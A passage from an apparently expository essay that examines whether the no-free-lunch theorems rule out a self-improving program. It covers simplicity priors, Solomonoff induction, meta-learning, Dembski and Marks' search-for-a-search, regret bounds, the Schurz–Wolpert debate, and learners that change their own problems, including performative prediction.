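GPT-3 could have learned this preference from the human text it was trained on. Goldblum and colleagues therefore repeated the test with GPT-2 networks whose parameters were still random. They used strings of ten binary digits and defined complexity as the length of the block that repeats, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Only 2 of the 1,024 strings have complexity 1. The untrained networks produced simple strings exponentially more often than complex ones, and the preference was even stronger in trained networks. The researchers also drew 100,000 longer strings each from untrained networks, trained networks and the uniform distribution. Both kinds of network produced simpler strings on average than the uniform distribution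 did.

The untrained result covers only one kind of simplicity, the repetition of a block. The digits of π are simple in Kolmogorov's sense, because a short program can generate them, but they never settle into a repeating block. In their 2026 review of the evidence, Ebtekar and colleagues describe a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionate share of a wide network's parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Narrow networks are related to short programs, but they are not the same. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the bias extends to all short programs.

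Wilson argues that the success of large networks requires no new theory. He explains it by a soft inductive bias, which leaves every function possible but favors some over others. For example, a second-degree polynomial does well on small datasets but cannot fit complicated curves, while an ordinary fifteenth-degree polynomial can fit those curves but does poorly on small datasets. Wilson adds a penalty to the fifteenth-degree polynomial that grows with the power of x, so that it uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. Across 100 fits at each dataset size, on three target functions of different complexity, the penalized polynomial did as well as or better than both of the others. Goldblum and colleagues similarly combined two image networks, a small one suited to small datasets and a large one suited to large datasets. The combination favored the small network when that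 network fitted the data, and it matched the better of the two in both settings.

Wilson also reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do, so added flexibility can come with a stronger preference for simplicity. He notes that researchers have long cited the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason to build a special model for each task, while the field has moved toward more general models. It went from hand-made features to one type of network for images and another for text, and then to transformers for almost everything. This history is hard to reconcile with step 5 of the argument, which implies that every gain in one area should bring an equal loss in another.

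### Simple in which language?

K(x) depends on the programming language. A program written in one language can run in another if an interpreter is put in front of it, so the complexities that two languages assign to any string differ by at most the length of an interpreter. Lattimore and Hutter expect the constants in their theorem to be around 100 to 500 bits for natural choices of language. This is negligible for a dataset of several gigabytes, but it is enough to determine which function is simpler when f₁(x) = x competes with a cubic on 19 whole numbers, because all the labels together take only about 81 bits. In a language with a built-in command for the cubic, the cubic is the simpler function.

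Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any distribution is a simplicity prior in some language, since one can assign the shortest codes to whatever the distribution makes most probable. Even Solomonoff's prior can take any shape on sequences up to a given length if one picks a strange enough computer. They conclude that "simplicity" could come to mean any preference one happens to have.

Their remedy is to choose the language based on what the learner can already access, which they call its information vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with a computer and an internet connection can produce it with a one-line download command. Short descriptions for a program running on such a computer can use every installed library and public dataset. Ebtekar and colleagues then prove a limit on the regret of Solomonoff induction from this vantage point, meaning how much worse it does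 than a given rival in hindsight. Up to a constant, its regret is at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks. A rival with next year's football results written into its code would easily beat Solomonoff induction at predicting them, but no small program can generate those results from what is available today.

The theorem answers the objection that the choice of language is arbitrary, at least for a learner with unlimited computing time, because any better language available to the learner is already part of its vantage point. The theorem does not guarantee accurate predictions, since in a patternless world Solomonoff induction would fail, as would any other method.

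### A method that no computer can run

No program can compute Solomonoff's prior, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce more output and which run forever. Nor can any computable substitute do well on all simple sequences. Given any computable predictor, one can write a short program that runs it and prints the opposite of whichever symbol it rates more likely. The resulting sequence is simple, but the predictor gets every symbol wrong. Yudkowsky's ranking therefore has no best computable learner.

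Practical systems can still partly approximate this ideal. Lattimore and Hutter suggest using ordinary compression programs as a stand-in for K(x). Ebtekar and colleagues describe work by Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained a network on the output of time-limited random programs to approximate Solomonoff induction on new sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues add that the training data cannot fully explain the network's success on unseen inputs, so it must have had a suitable bias before training.

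Goldblum and colleagues point out that a standard transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input, so it cannot carry out many simple algorithms that need more steps. It instead learns shortcuts that fail on new cases. A self-improving system could do better on a wide range of patterned problems by removing such limits, and in principle it would lose only a few bits on the patternless ones.

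### Evidence about the past

The compression results show that the data people have already collected are far from uniform. We can conclude that tomorrow's problems will also have short descriptions only if we assume that the future resembles the past, which is Hume's problem again. Ebtekar and colleagues raise this objection to Goldblum and colleagues. They agree that simple structure explains why learning works, but ask what standard of simplicity is being used and why we should expect the structure to continue.

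Without any appeal to induction, the evidence rules out a uniform distribution over the whole record, past and future. Data from such a distribution would almost certainly not compress, but the data seen so far do. However, they also fit a distribution that is orderly up to today and uniform from tomorrow onwards, and no amount of old data can refute that one. It resembles the case in which the first two boxes follow a pattern and a fair coin decides the third.

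Researchers mostly collect datasets that they expect a program to learn from, and problems that nobody has managed to learn are less likely to become benchmarks. Benchmarks therefore probably overstate how much structure an arbitrary problem has. This weakens the claim that all real problems are simple, but a self-improving system would not need all of them to be simple.

Defending step 4 by rejecting induction also removes the grounds for every other prediction from experience. If the distribution turns uniform tomorrow, a program's next version can be expected to do no better than its present one, and neither can be expected to beat a random guess. An engineer who declines to upgrade, a doctor who prescribes the usual drug and a critic who expects AI progress to stall would all be guessing too.

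## Whether a learner can learn to learn better

The learners discussed so far keep the same bias on every task. A self-improving system is supposed to change its bias with experience, so that it handles its hundredth task better than its first. In meta-learning, a system uses experience on earlier tasks to choose or change the algorithm it applies to later ones. According to step 3 of the argument, such a system is still one algorithm, so the no-free-lunch theorems cover it however often it rewrites itself.

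### A self-modifying program is one algorithm

Step 3 is correct. Suppose a program makes a query, receives an observation, and then runs its current code, which may replace itself with new code. The second version of the code depends only on the first version and the first observation. The third depends only on the second version and the second observation, so it is determined by the original code and the first two observations. By the same reasoning, the original code and the observations so far determine the current code, which determines the next query. The whole series of rewrites is therefore a single rule from past observations to the next choice. This also holds if the rewrites are random, because the theorem covers randomized algorithms.

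The same holds for a series of tasks. Suppose a player faces a hundred rows of three boxes, one row after another. We can treat the rows as one problem with 300 inputs. If every way of filling the 300 boxes is equally likely, any box in the hundredth row holds a coin with probability 1/2, whatever the first 99 rows contained. So a player who has revised its rule 99 times does, on average, exactly as well on that row as on the first.

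However, step 3 does not imply that a single algorithm performs equally well at every stage. The player's rule for the hundredth row can use everything seen in the first 99, which helps whenever the rows have something in common.

### Learning which way the values run

In the earlier example, the values in each row either never decrease or never increase. Suppose now that all rows run in the same direction, that the two directions are equally likely at the start, and that the four possible rows within each direction are also equally likely. A player who knows the direction finds a coin on the first look three quarters of the time, compared with half the time for a player who does not.

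Now let a player who does not know the direction open both end boxes in every row, and score only the first look. If the two ends differ, the player learns the direction. They differ in half of the rows, so after k rows the player is still ignorant with probability 1/2^k. Its chance of finding a coin on the next first look is

3/4 − (1/4) × (1/2)^k.

| Rows already seen | Direction still unknown | First look succeeds, same direction throughout | First look succeeds, direction redrawn for each row |
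|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 68.8% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 74.2% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 75.0% | 50% |

The shortfalls, 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, add up to 1/2. However many rows follow, the player can expect to find at most half a coin fewer than someone who knew the direction from the start.

In the last column, a new coin toss decides the direction for each row, so earlier rows carry no information about the next one. Yet any single row has the same distribution over problems in both columns: 1/4 each for 000 and 111, and 1/8 each for 001, 011, 100 and 110. Whether learning to learn helps therefore depends on how tasks are related to each other, which P(f) for a single task does not describe.

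Even when the direction changes at random, a player with two looks per row finds a coin more often on average by opening both ends than by opening the first two boxes. A player who starts without knowing that the rows are ordered could still learn this from experience.

The player also assumes that the direction stays the same. If the direction alternated from row to row, a player who repeated the previous row's direction would look at the wrong end whenever that row had revealed it, and would find a coin only a quarter of the time. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, calls this general difficulty the "meta-level no-free-lunch". Any procedure for choosing procedures is itself a procedure, with assumptions that it cannot check from within. Fauriat's argument for this is philosophical and does not include a theorem.

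Learning to learn does lead to a regress of assumptions, but those at a higher level can be much weaker than those they replace. "The direction stays the same" covers two worlds, including the one covered by "the values never decrease", and the extra generality costs half a coin. A player could also divide its initial trust equally between "stays the same", "alternates" and "is redrawn each time". By the earlier argument about mixtures, its predictions would be at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, worse in total than those of a player who knew which was true. It would still do badly on some sequences, but on fewer than before.

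### What a better search costs

Learning the direction amounts to finding a better way to search. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) argue that finding one is at least as hard as the search it helps with. Both are proponents of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent agent must have made complex organisms, and they use such results to argue against Darwinian evolution. Their mathematics covers searches in general, so it would also apply to a program that looks for a better version of itself.

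Dembski and Marks represent a search by a probability distribution over the places where it may end up. If the target is one square of a 4 × 4 grid, a blind search hits it with probability p = 1/16, so the search has a difficulty of −log₂ p = 4 bits. A hint that raises the probability to q adds log₂(q/p) bits, which they call active information. A searcher who knows that the target is in the right-hand column has q = 1/4 and gains 2 bits.

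A hint can also mislead. In one of their examples, a searcher is equally inclined to look in the right-hand column and in the bottom three rows. If the target is in the lower right corner, the chance of success is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/12 = 1/6, a gain of 1.4 bits. If it is in the lower left corner, the chance is 1/24, a loss of 0.6 bits.

To measure the difficulty of finding a good search, Dembski and Marks suppose that someone draws one at random from all the probability distributions over the squares. With three squares, these distributions form a triangle, and equal areas of the triangle have equal probability. They extend this uniform measure to any number of squares and justify it by Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities when there is no prior information. Their basic bound, which they cite from earlier work, then follows in three steps:

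1. The average of all the distributions is the uniform one, so a randomly drawn search hits the target with probability p on average.
2. Suppose a fraction r of the searches hit it with probability at least q. The average is then at least r × q, so r can be at most p/q.
3. Drawing one of these good searches is therefore an event of probability at most p/q, and its difficulty is at least log₂(q/p) bits. This is exactly the active information that the good search supplies.

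So a better search costs at least as much information as it saves. Dembski and Marks then prove that the cost is usually far higher. With K squares and one target, the fraction of searches that hit it with probability at least q is (1 − q)^(K − 1). For the 4 × 4 grid, this gives:

| Required chance of success | Information saved | Information needed to find such a search |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1 bit | 2.9 bits |
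| 1/4 | 2 bits | 6.2 bits |
| 1/2 | 3 bits | 15 bits |
| 3/4 | 3.6 bits | 30 bits |

Dembski also defends a bound of this type in *The conservation of information*. His *Nature's Missing Law of Information* presents a 2025 monograph that turns the bound into a general law, under which searches only redistribute existing information.

Dembski and Marks add that, without information about the target, any non-uniform search does worse than random search on average. *On a Remark by Robert J. Marks and William A. Dembski* (2012) calls this surprising, since the earlier no-free-lunch theorems suggest a tie. The discrepancy comes from averaging the logarithms of the success probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. Suppose a search gives half of the 16 squares a probability of 3/32 each and the other half 1/32 each. If every square is equally likely to be the target, the search succeeds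 with probability 1/16, so by the ordinary measure it does as well as blind search. But measured in bits, it gains 0.58 when the target is in the first half and loses 1 when it is in the second, for an average loss of 0.21 bits.

### Objections to the uniform measure over searches

How hard it is to find a better search depends on the collection it is drawn from. In the uniform collection, nearly all searches do about as well as choosing squares at random. With a million squares, of which 1% are targets, a randomly drawn search has on average a 1% chance of hitting a target, with a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points. A search twice as good is a hundred standard deviations above the average, so drawing one at random is practically impossible.

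The player who learns the direction chooses between only two searches, which takes one bit of information. That bit raises the chance of success on each first look from 1/2 to 3/4, a gain of log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, which adds up to about 58 bits over 100 rows. Under the uniform measure over all ways of searching the 100 rows, finding such a search would require at least that much information. The player needs only one bit because the rows share a direction, and it gets that bit from the boxes it opens.

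The biologist Joe Felsenstein makes a similar objection on behalf of himself and Tom English in *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (Panda's Thumb, 2015). English's earlier work on optimizers supplied the roulette-wheel comparison. They accept the theorems in a later paper by Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert, but object that the collection contains many "irrelevant and downright crazy searches", including ones that ignore fitness or prefer less fit organisms. Requiring that organisms reproduce, and that their fitness affects how well they do so, rules out most of these searches. The laws of physics narrow the collection further because many genes interact only weakly, so a small genetic change usually has a small effect on fitness.

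Ewert replied that the helpful fitness landscape still needs explaining. He argued that a process biased towards producing birds is at least as improbable as birds. Felsenstein answers that ordinary physics and self-reproduction may be enough to explain it. They disagree about where the regularities of nature came from. A self-improving program can exploit those regularities whatever their origin, so the dispute does not affect whether it can improve.

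The mathematician Olle Häggström raised a related objection to Dembski's 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, which assumed a uniform distribution over fitness functions rather than over searches. In *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, he points out that under this assumption, changing one letter of a person's DNA would be as harmful as assembling a new genome at random, so given the human mutation rate, nobody would be alive. He adds that uniform distributions have "no privileged status" as descriptions of what the laws of nature produce. In *How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?*, he compares the case to a uniform distribution over images, under which a picture is almost certain to be just grey.

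Häggström analysed the search for a search in less detail. In a footnote to a preprint of his paper, Häggström (2005) said that Dembski's early work on it made no difference to his verdict. When Dembski and Marks later answered his criticism, he replied with an essay, which the Panda's Thumb post *Häggström* (2007) announced under the heading "Uniform distribution is a model assumption". A uniform distribution over searches is as much an assumption as one over functions. Someone who uses the theorem to show that self-improvement is too difficult therefore has to argue that a program picks its successors much as a uniform draw would.

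Dembski's slogan about redistributing information is compatible with meta-learning, in which a learner moves information about its tasks from observations into its own code. The learner can't do this if it never receives informative observations.

### What meta-learning has to assume

In 2005 Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost argued that the no-free-lunch theorems do not rule out meta-learning. They relied on the weak assumption, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe, that the distribution over learning problems is not uniform. If the same process keeps supplying the tasks, a meta-learner can discover the tendencies of that process from experience, without anybody specifying them in advance.

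The boxes show that a non-uniform distribution over problems is not enough for meta-learning. When a coin toss decides the direction of each row, the distribution is far from uniform, but no amount of experience improves the first look. Meta-learning also requires that some algorithms do better than others on future tasks, and that earlier tasks carry information about which algorithms those are.

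*Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem* (Liu and Guyon, 2021) studies the first condition separately. It considers a system that recommends one of a finite number of algorithms for each new task. Tasks come independently from one fixed "meta-distribution", and the system has seen enough of them to know this distribution perfectly. The paper compares four strategies, called Random, Mean, Greedy and Optimal, and identifies conditions under which recommendation can in a sense "defeat" the no-free-lunch theorem.

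We can apply their question to the choice of which box to open first. If both directions are equally common, all three choices succeed half the time, so even a perfectly informed system does no better than a random recommendation. If 80% of rows are non-decreasing, box 3 succeeds with probability 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 65%, compared with an average of 50% for a box chosen at random. Liu and Guyon also measure the complexity of meta-learning by the size of the smallest set of complementary algorithms. Opening box 1 and box 3 are complementary choices because each finds a coin in some rows where the other fails.

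A hyper-heuristic is an algorithm that searches for other search algorithms, much as Yampolskiy's self-improving system searches for its successor. In 2009 Riccardo Poli and Mario Graff proved that hyper-heuristics can have a free lunch in some practical situations. This is possible because each algorithm can be treated as an input and its score as the value at that input, so all ways of searching among the algorithms tie only if the possible tables of scores meet Igel and Toussaint's condition.

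In the box example, the three algorithms "open box 1 first", "open box 2 first" and "open box 3 first" score 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 when values never decrease, and 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 when they never increase. The three scores could be arranged in six ways, but only these two occur, so the condition fails. A hyper-heuristic should test box 1 first. If it scores 3/4, the search is over, and if it scores 1/4, box 3 must be best. This takes 1.5 tests on average. Testing in a random order takes two, and starting with box 2 takes 2.5, because its score is 1/2 in both cases. The second-level search succeeds because the first-level problems have structure.

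There is also practical evidence that learning to choose among algorithms can help. Simulated annealing is a search method with a "temperature" that controls how readily it moves to a worse point. Wolpert reports that adjusting such settings by cross-validation during a search has led to faster convergence on the best solution. He also describes stacking, which learns to combine the predictions of other methods. Stacking outperformed 203 algorithms for predicting links in networks by combining them. These are improvements within one kind of task, and they show that the tasks had enough in common for past performance to be a useful guide.

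Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask what could justify the assumption that such relationships will continue. Justifying it by past success would be circular, for the reasons Hume gave. Another branch of learning theory avoids the question by making no assumption about the sequence of tasks.

### A guarantee that holds on every sequence

Suppose a forecaster has to predict 1,000 outcomes, each 0 or 1, and can consult ten strategies before each prediction. The forecaster's regret is how many more errors it makes than the strategy that turns out to be the best of the ten. One method keeps expected regret to at most about 34, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

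A forecaster can fail badly if it takes the simplest approach and copies whichever strategy has the best record so far. Suppose one strategy errs in every odd round, a second errs in every even round, and the forecaster breaks ties in favour of the first. In round 1 it copies the first strategy and errs. The second now leads, so the forecaster copies it in round 2 and errs again. The strategies are then tied, and the cycle repeats. After 1,000 rounds, the forecaster has made 1,000 errors, and each strategy has made 500.

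The remedy is to spread the risk. Let K be the number of strategies and n the number of rounds.

1. Give each strategy a weight of 1. In every round, pick a strategy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and copy its prediction.
2. After the round, multiply the weight of each strategy that erred by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number.
3. If the best strategy makes L errors in all, its final weight is e^(−ηL). The total weight of all strategies is at least this large.
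4. If the forecaster errs with probability p in some round, a share p of the total weight was on strategies that erred. The total therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − p(1 − e^(−η)), which is never more than e^(−ηp + η²/8). After n rounds, the total weight is at most K × e^(−ηE + η²n/8), where E is the forecaster's expected number of errors.
5. Comparing steps 3 and 4 gives E − L ≤ (ln K)/η + ηn/8. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln K / n), and it then equals

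√(n ln K / 2).

With ten strategies and 1,000 rounds, each error cuts a strategy's weight by about 13%, and the limit on regret is √1,151, or about 34. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi present this standard form of the bound in their 2006 textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. The proof requires only that the outcome of a round does not depend on the forecaster's random pick in that round, and it does not use any distribution over sequences.

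The limit on extra errors grows slowly with the number of strategies, and a million strategies would raise it only to 83. It also grows more slowly than the number of rounds. With ten strategies over 100,000 rounds, the limit is 339, or about one extra error every 300 rounds. If one strategy is nearly perfect, the forecaster will be nearly perfect too in the long run, even without knowing in advance which one to trust.

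A self-improving program could treat ten versions of itself as the strategies. But the method requires the result every version would have had in each round. If the program can run only one version at a time, it gets only that version's result. The standard guarantee for this case is √(2nK ln K), or about 215 extra errors in 1,000 rounds.

Now suppose a fair coin decides all 1,000 outcomes. Every forecaster can expect 500 errors, including the one with the guarantee. If the ten strategies make unrelated predictions, the luckiest of them will make about 476 errors on average. The forecaster's expected regret is therefore about 24, which is within the limit of 34. The guarantee holds but is worthless here, because the forecaster does no better than guessing.

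This example also shows how regret bounds fit with the no-free-lunch theorems. If all sequences are equally likely, each outcome is a fair coin flip, and every method averages 500 errors. The forecaster beats a bad strategy by a lot on a tiny share of sequences and loses to it by a little on many others, so the differences cancel. In Wolpert's terms, the theorems compare the expected performance of two algorithms "in isolation", while a regret bound compares them on the same sequence.

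### Schurz and Wolpert on whether this justifies induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz argued in his 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved* that guarantees of this kind justify induction. He calls the forecaster's approach meta-induction, since it applies induction to the records of other methods. According to Schurz, one can prove that meta-induction will do as well in the long run as the best method available to the forecaster, even though nobody can prove that any method will succeed. Ordinary inductive methods have had the best records so far, so meta-induction supports using them. *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-induction* (2022) sets out the apparent conflict between meta-induction's optimality and the no-free-lunch theorem, which it describes as a radicalized version of Hume's scepticism.

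Wolpert accepts the guarantees but rejects the conclusion. He translates the forecasting problem into supervised learning, where the forecaster and all its rivals have an average error of 1/2 over all possible sequences. Head-to-head comparisons on the same sequence give no reason to prefer one method to another under the usual form of Bayesian decision theory. Someone with a definite prior should choose the method with the best expected score.

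Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that Wolpert's average depends on a uniform prior, which gives probability zero to the infinite sequences on which meta-induction permanently outperforms inferior methods. There are uncountably many such sequences, though, and Schurz argues that they are the only ones on which an intelligent method has any chance. Excluding them from the start assumes what the sceptic was supposed to show. Like Sterkenburg and Grünwald, he also rejects Wolpert's average over all priors because it is a uniform prior over priors.

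Wolpert is right that a Bayesian who fully trusts a prior has no use for a regret bound. But a prior gives a reason to avoid meta-induction only if it favours another method. The uniform prior favours none, because all methods have the same expected number of errors under it. For someone with no prior worth trusting, a limit on regret is a reason to prefer meta-induction to committing permanently to one of the ten strategies. As the coin flips show, it is not a reason to expect accurate predictions, so that part of Hume's problem remains.

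Schurz and Wolpert also disagree about the short run. Schurz concedes that meta-induction has a small regret there, but considers this acceptable because the method does well in regular environments and avoids heavy losses in irregular ones. He cites computer simulations with Paul Thorn in support. Wolpert objects that scientists compare only a few theories at a time and do not change their preferred theory after every observation, so the guarantees are weak when applied to actual science.

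Part of the exchange rests on a misunderstanding. Wolpert attributes to Schurz a prior that treats every frequency of ones as equally likely, as Laplace's rule does, and objects that statistical physics treats every pattern as equally likely. Schurz answers that he never endorsed a particular prior, and that those who use this one mean it as a degree of belief, not as a description of physical systems.

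Wolpert still objects that anti-cross-validation succeeds under some distributions where cross-validation fails, so no method is guaranteed to succeed whenever some other method does. Schurz agrees about the distributions but replies that his theorem covers only accessible methods. If the meta-inductivist can see a rival method's predictions, it can add that method to its pool and will then approach the rival's success wherever the rival is best.

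This reply answers the objection for any particular rival. But the enlarged pool defines a new meta-inductivist, and someone can construct a new rival that does the opposite of whatever it does. No pool includes every possible method. A program that weights its own versions by their records can therefore limit its regret relative to the versions it has written, but the guarantee does not cover a better version it has not written.

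## Learners that change or choose the problems they face

Meta-learning changes only the learner, but a self-improving program may also change the tasks. For example, a coding agent that tidies up a large program makes its own later work on that program easier. Step 4 of the argument against self-improvement excludes this possibility through the fixed-distribution assumption, which holds that P(f) does not depend on what the learner does.

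### Problems that change by themselves

Theorem 2 of Wolpert and Macready's 1997 paper covers functions that change during the search. The search begins on some function, and before each later query a rule turns the current function into a new one. The rule may differ from one query to the next. For any starting function, all algorithms perform equally well on average over all such rules. The theorem excludes the first query, because no rule has acted by then and an algorithm may start at a good input.

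The theorem holds whether an algorithm is scored on the value each input had when the algorithm evaluated it or on the value that input has at the end. The first score suits a hunter who eats each catch at once, and the second suits an investor who still owns every share they bought.

The three boxes show why the algorithms tie. There are eight ways to fill them, and a rule specifies which filling replaces each one. If no two fillings may have the same replacement, there are 8! = 40,320 rules. Whatever the boxes hold now, 7! = 5,040 of these rules lead to any given filling. Averaging over the rules therefore has the same effect as refilling the boxes by coin toss before every look, so no choice of box is better than another.

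The tie can disappear once the player knows the rule. Wolpert and Macready give the example of a shift, in which every value moves one place between queries. An algorithm that moves with the shift sees the same value every time, while other algorithms do not. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of three boxes holds a coin, and the contents then move one place to the right between looks, with those of box 3 going to box 1. The player opens box 1. If it holds a coin, the player follows that coin to box 2, and otherwise opens box 3. In two looks, this player sees a coin 1.25 times on average, compared with once for a player who ignores the first result. If the contents move to the left instead, the same strategy sees a coin only 0.75 times on average.

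Wolpert and Macready require each rule for changing the function to be one-to-one, meaning that different functions stay different. Without this requirement, they explain, the functions could narrow to a set on which some algorithms do better than others. They left that case to future work.

We can produce such narrowing by lifting the partitions between the boxes and tilting the row, so that any coins slide to the right-hand end. The fillings 100, 010 and 001 all become 001, and 110, 101 and 011 all become 011. If the eight fillings were equally likely before, the four that remain have these probabilities:

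| Filling after tilting | Probability |
|---|---|
| 000 | 1/8 |
| 001 | 3/8 |
| 011 | 3/8 |
| 111 | 1/8 |

Box 3 now holds a coin with probability 7/8, and box 1 with probability 1/8. A one-to-one rule could not produce this, because it only shuffles the eight fillings, which leaves a uniform distribution uniform. The one-to-one requirement matters for individual rules like this one but makes no difference to the average over all rules, since 8⁷ of the 8⁸ unrestricted rules lead from any given filling to any other.

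The rules in Theorem 2 depend on the time but not on the algorithm, so the theorem covers a world that changes by itself but not a player who decides whether to tilt the row.

### A champion and its worst opponent

Equality can also fail when nothing in the world changes, as in the earlier game with sixteen payoff tables from *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*. Wolpert and Macready use the game as an example of self-play, in which programs train against each other to produce a champion that then faces an opponent the designer does not control.

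The player tests some of the four combinations of move and reply, then commits to the move with the best prospects. The expected worst-case payoff is the share of tables on which that move pays 1 against both replies:

| Tests before choosing a move | Expected worst-case payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 4/16 |
| One reply to the first move | 6/16 |
| One reply to each move | 6/16 |
| Both replies to the first move | 7/16 |

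A move is safe if it scores 1 against both replies. The probability that a move is safe is 1/4 before it is tested and 1/2 after it has passed one test.

- If the player tests one reply to each move, at least one move passes with probability 3/4. The player chooses it, and it is safe half the time, which gives 3/4 × 1/2 = 6/16.
- If the player tests the first move fully, it is safe with probability 1/4. Otherwise the player takes the second move untested, which is safe with probability 1/4. The total is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16.

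Testing each move once is no better than testing only one. If the first move passes, testing the second cannot reveal anything better, and if the first fails, the player will choose the second anyway. Testing the first move again is useful because it can expose a weakness while the player can still switch.

In this small game, full testing does at least as well on every table as testing each move once, provided the player keeps the first move when both pass. It does better on only one table, where the first move scores 1 against the tested reply and 0 against the other, and the second move always scores 1.

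Wolpert and Macready also analyse larger games, in which the player has l moves, the opponent has l replies to each, payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and training allows l tests. With ten moves, a champion chosen without tests has an expected worst-case payoff of about 0.091. Testing each move once raises this to 0.100, and testing one move against all ten replies raises it to 0.123. As the number of moves grows, the advantage of fully testing one move over not testing approaches about 37%. In their simulations, fully testing one move did at least as well as testing each move once in 62% to 74% of games, depending on the number of moves.

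They also distinguish two design problems in biology. When the aim is to evolve a light-sensing organ, the score depends only on designs that evolution has tried, and the usual theorem applies. When the aim is an organism that will survive the years after a major change in its ecosystem, the score depends on conditions nobody has tested, and the theorem may fail.

These results still assume a fixed payoff table. The player chooses which entries to look up, but cannot alter them or decide which game to play, and every table is equally likely whatever the player does. The results therefore do not apply to learners that choose their own tasks.

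### A distribution that depends on the algorithm

If the learner can affect which problem it faces, we have to write its expected score as

E(a) = Σ_f s(f, a) P(f | a),

where s(f, a) is the score of algorithm a on problem f, and P(f | a) is the probability of facing f when the learner uses a. Wolpert starts his derivation of the inner-product formula with a term of this kind, the probability of f given the algorithm and the number of queries. In the next line he replaces it with P(f). This is correct if the world sets the problem without regard to the algorithm, as it does in the search problems he has in mind. A learner that can tilt the boxes breaks this step.

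The no-free-lunch theorem still shows that Σ_f s(f, a) is the same for every algorithm. But this implies that E(a) is the same too only if each problem has the same weight for every algorithm. If two algorithms lead to different problems, their scores are weighted differently, and equal totals no longer imply equal averages. In Wolpert's geometric picture, the vector that describes the world now depends on the algorithm.

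The difference between an old version a and a new version b has two parts:

E(b) − E(a) = Σ_f [s(f, b) − s(f, a)] P(f | a) + Σ_f s(f, b) [P(f | b) − P(f | a)].

The first sum is the change in skill on the problems the old version faced, and the second is the effect of facing different problems. If P(f | a) is uniform, the first sum is zero by the theorem, but the second need not be. For example, a player who opens box 3 finds a coin half the time. If the player tilts the row first, the success rate rises to 7/8, and the whole gain of 3/8 comes from the second sum.

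**Restoring the fixed distribution.** A defender of step 4 can answer by redefining a problem as a complete table of responses, which gives the learner's next observation after every possible history of actions and observations. The learner can choose which part of the table to experience but cannot change the table, so the distribution over tables is fixed.

If every table of responses is equally likely, all learners again tie on average. No history occurs twice, so each observation is like a fresh roll of a die, whatever the learner did before. Tilting the row no longer helps, because the average includes as many tables where the coins vanish as tables where they slide to the right.

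But this average assumes that actions have no dependable effects. A box the player has just filled is as likely to be empty as full, and a program that saved its revised code to disk would read back random bits. Step 4 would then rule out more than general self-improvement, because no program could rely on keeping its changes. Some tables are far more probable than others in a world where disks keep what is written to them and coins slide downhill.

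### Sorting a list before searching it

Computers often change a problem to make it easier. Suppose a list holds a million different items in random order, and a program has to find one of them. Whatever order it looks in, it needs about 500,000 looks on average. Once the list is sorted, the program can keep checking the middle of the remaining range, as with the non-decreasing functions earlier. It then needs at most 20 looks, since 2²⁰ is more than a million.

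Sorting is a many-to-one change of the kind that Theorem 2 excludes, because it turns each of the 1,000,000! possible orders of the items into the same order. The program therefore does not have to assume anything about the list's initial order. It must still assume that the list will stay sorted and that it is allowed to move items as well as read them. The black-box model of the 1997 paper allows only reading.

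The improvement has a price. Merge sort, a standard method, needs up to about 19 million comparisons for a list of this length. If a comparison costs as much as a look, sorting pays for itself after 38 searches:

| Number of searches | Total cost without sorting | Total cost with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 million | 19 million |
| 38 | 19 million | 19 million |
| 1,000 | 500 million | 19 million |

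A program that remembered every item from the sort would not need to look at the list again. The 20 looks are for a program without that memory, such as a later version that is given the sorted list. A coding agent that writes documentation and tests similarly makes work easier for its successors. This saves effort overall only if the later work is long enough for the savings to exceed the effort of writing them.

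### Predictions that change their own data

A learner can also alter its problems without intending to. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take that road and it fills up. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three colleagues named this performative prediction. In their framework, the distribution of the data depends on the model in use.

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability θ that a certain kind of bank will fail. Some depositors withdraw their money when they hear a high figure, so the true probability of failure is 0.2 + 0.6θ. The forecaster's score is the average squared error, counting a failure as 1 and a survival as 0, so lower is better.

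| Announced probability | True probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

Suppose the forecaster starts at 0% and repeatedly updates the announcement to match the latest failure rate. The announcements are then 0%, 20%, 32%, 39% and so on, approaching 50%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, meaning that the model is the best one for the data it causes. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model.

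A stable point need not be the best choice for a forecaster that takes its own influence into account, and here it is the worst. Announcing 50% is perfectly accurate, but it makes the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss. The forecaster can reduce its error from 0.25 to 0.20 by announcing either 0%, which keeps most banks open, or 100%, which ruins most of them. Both announcements have the same error, so the score does not favour the one that saves the banks.

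A learner can therefore change P(f) quite easily, even by accident. Whether the change is an improvement depends on what else one measures.

### Easier problems and better learners

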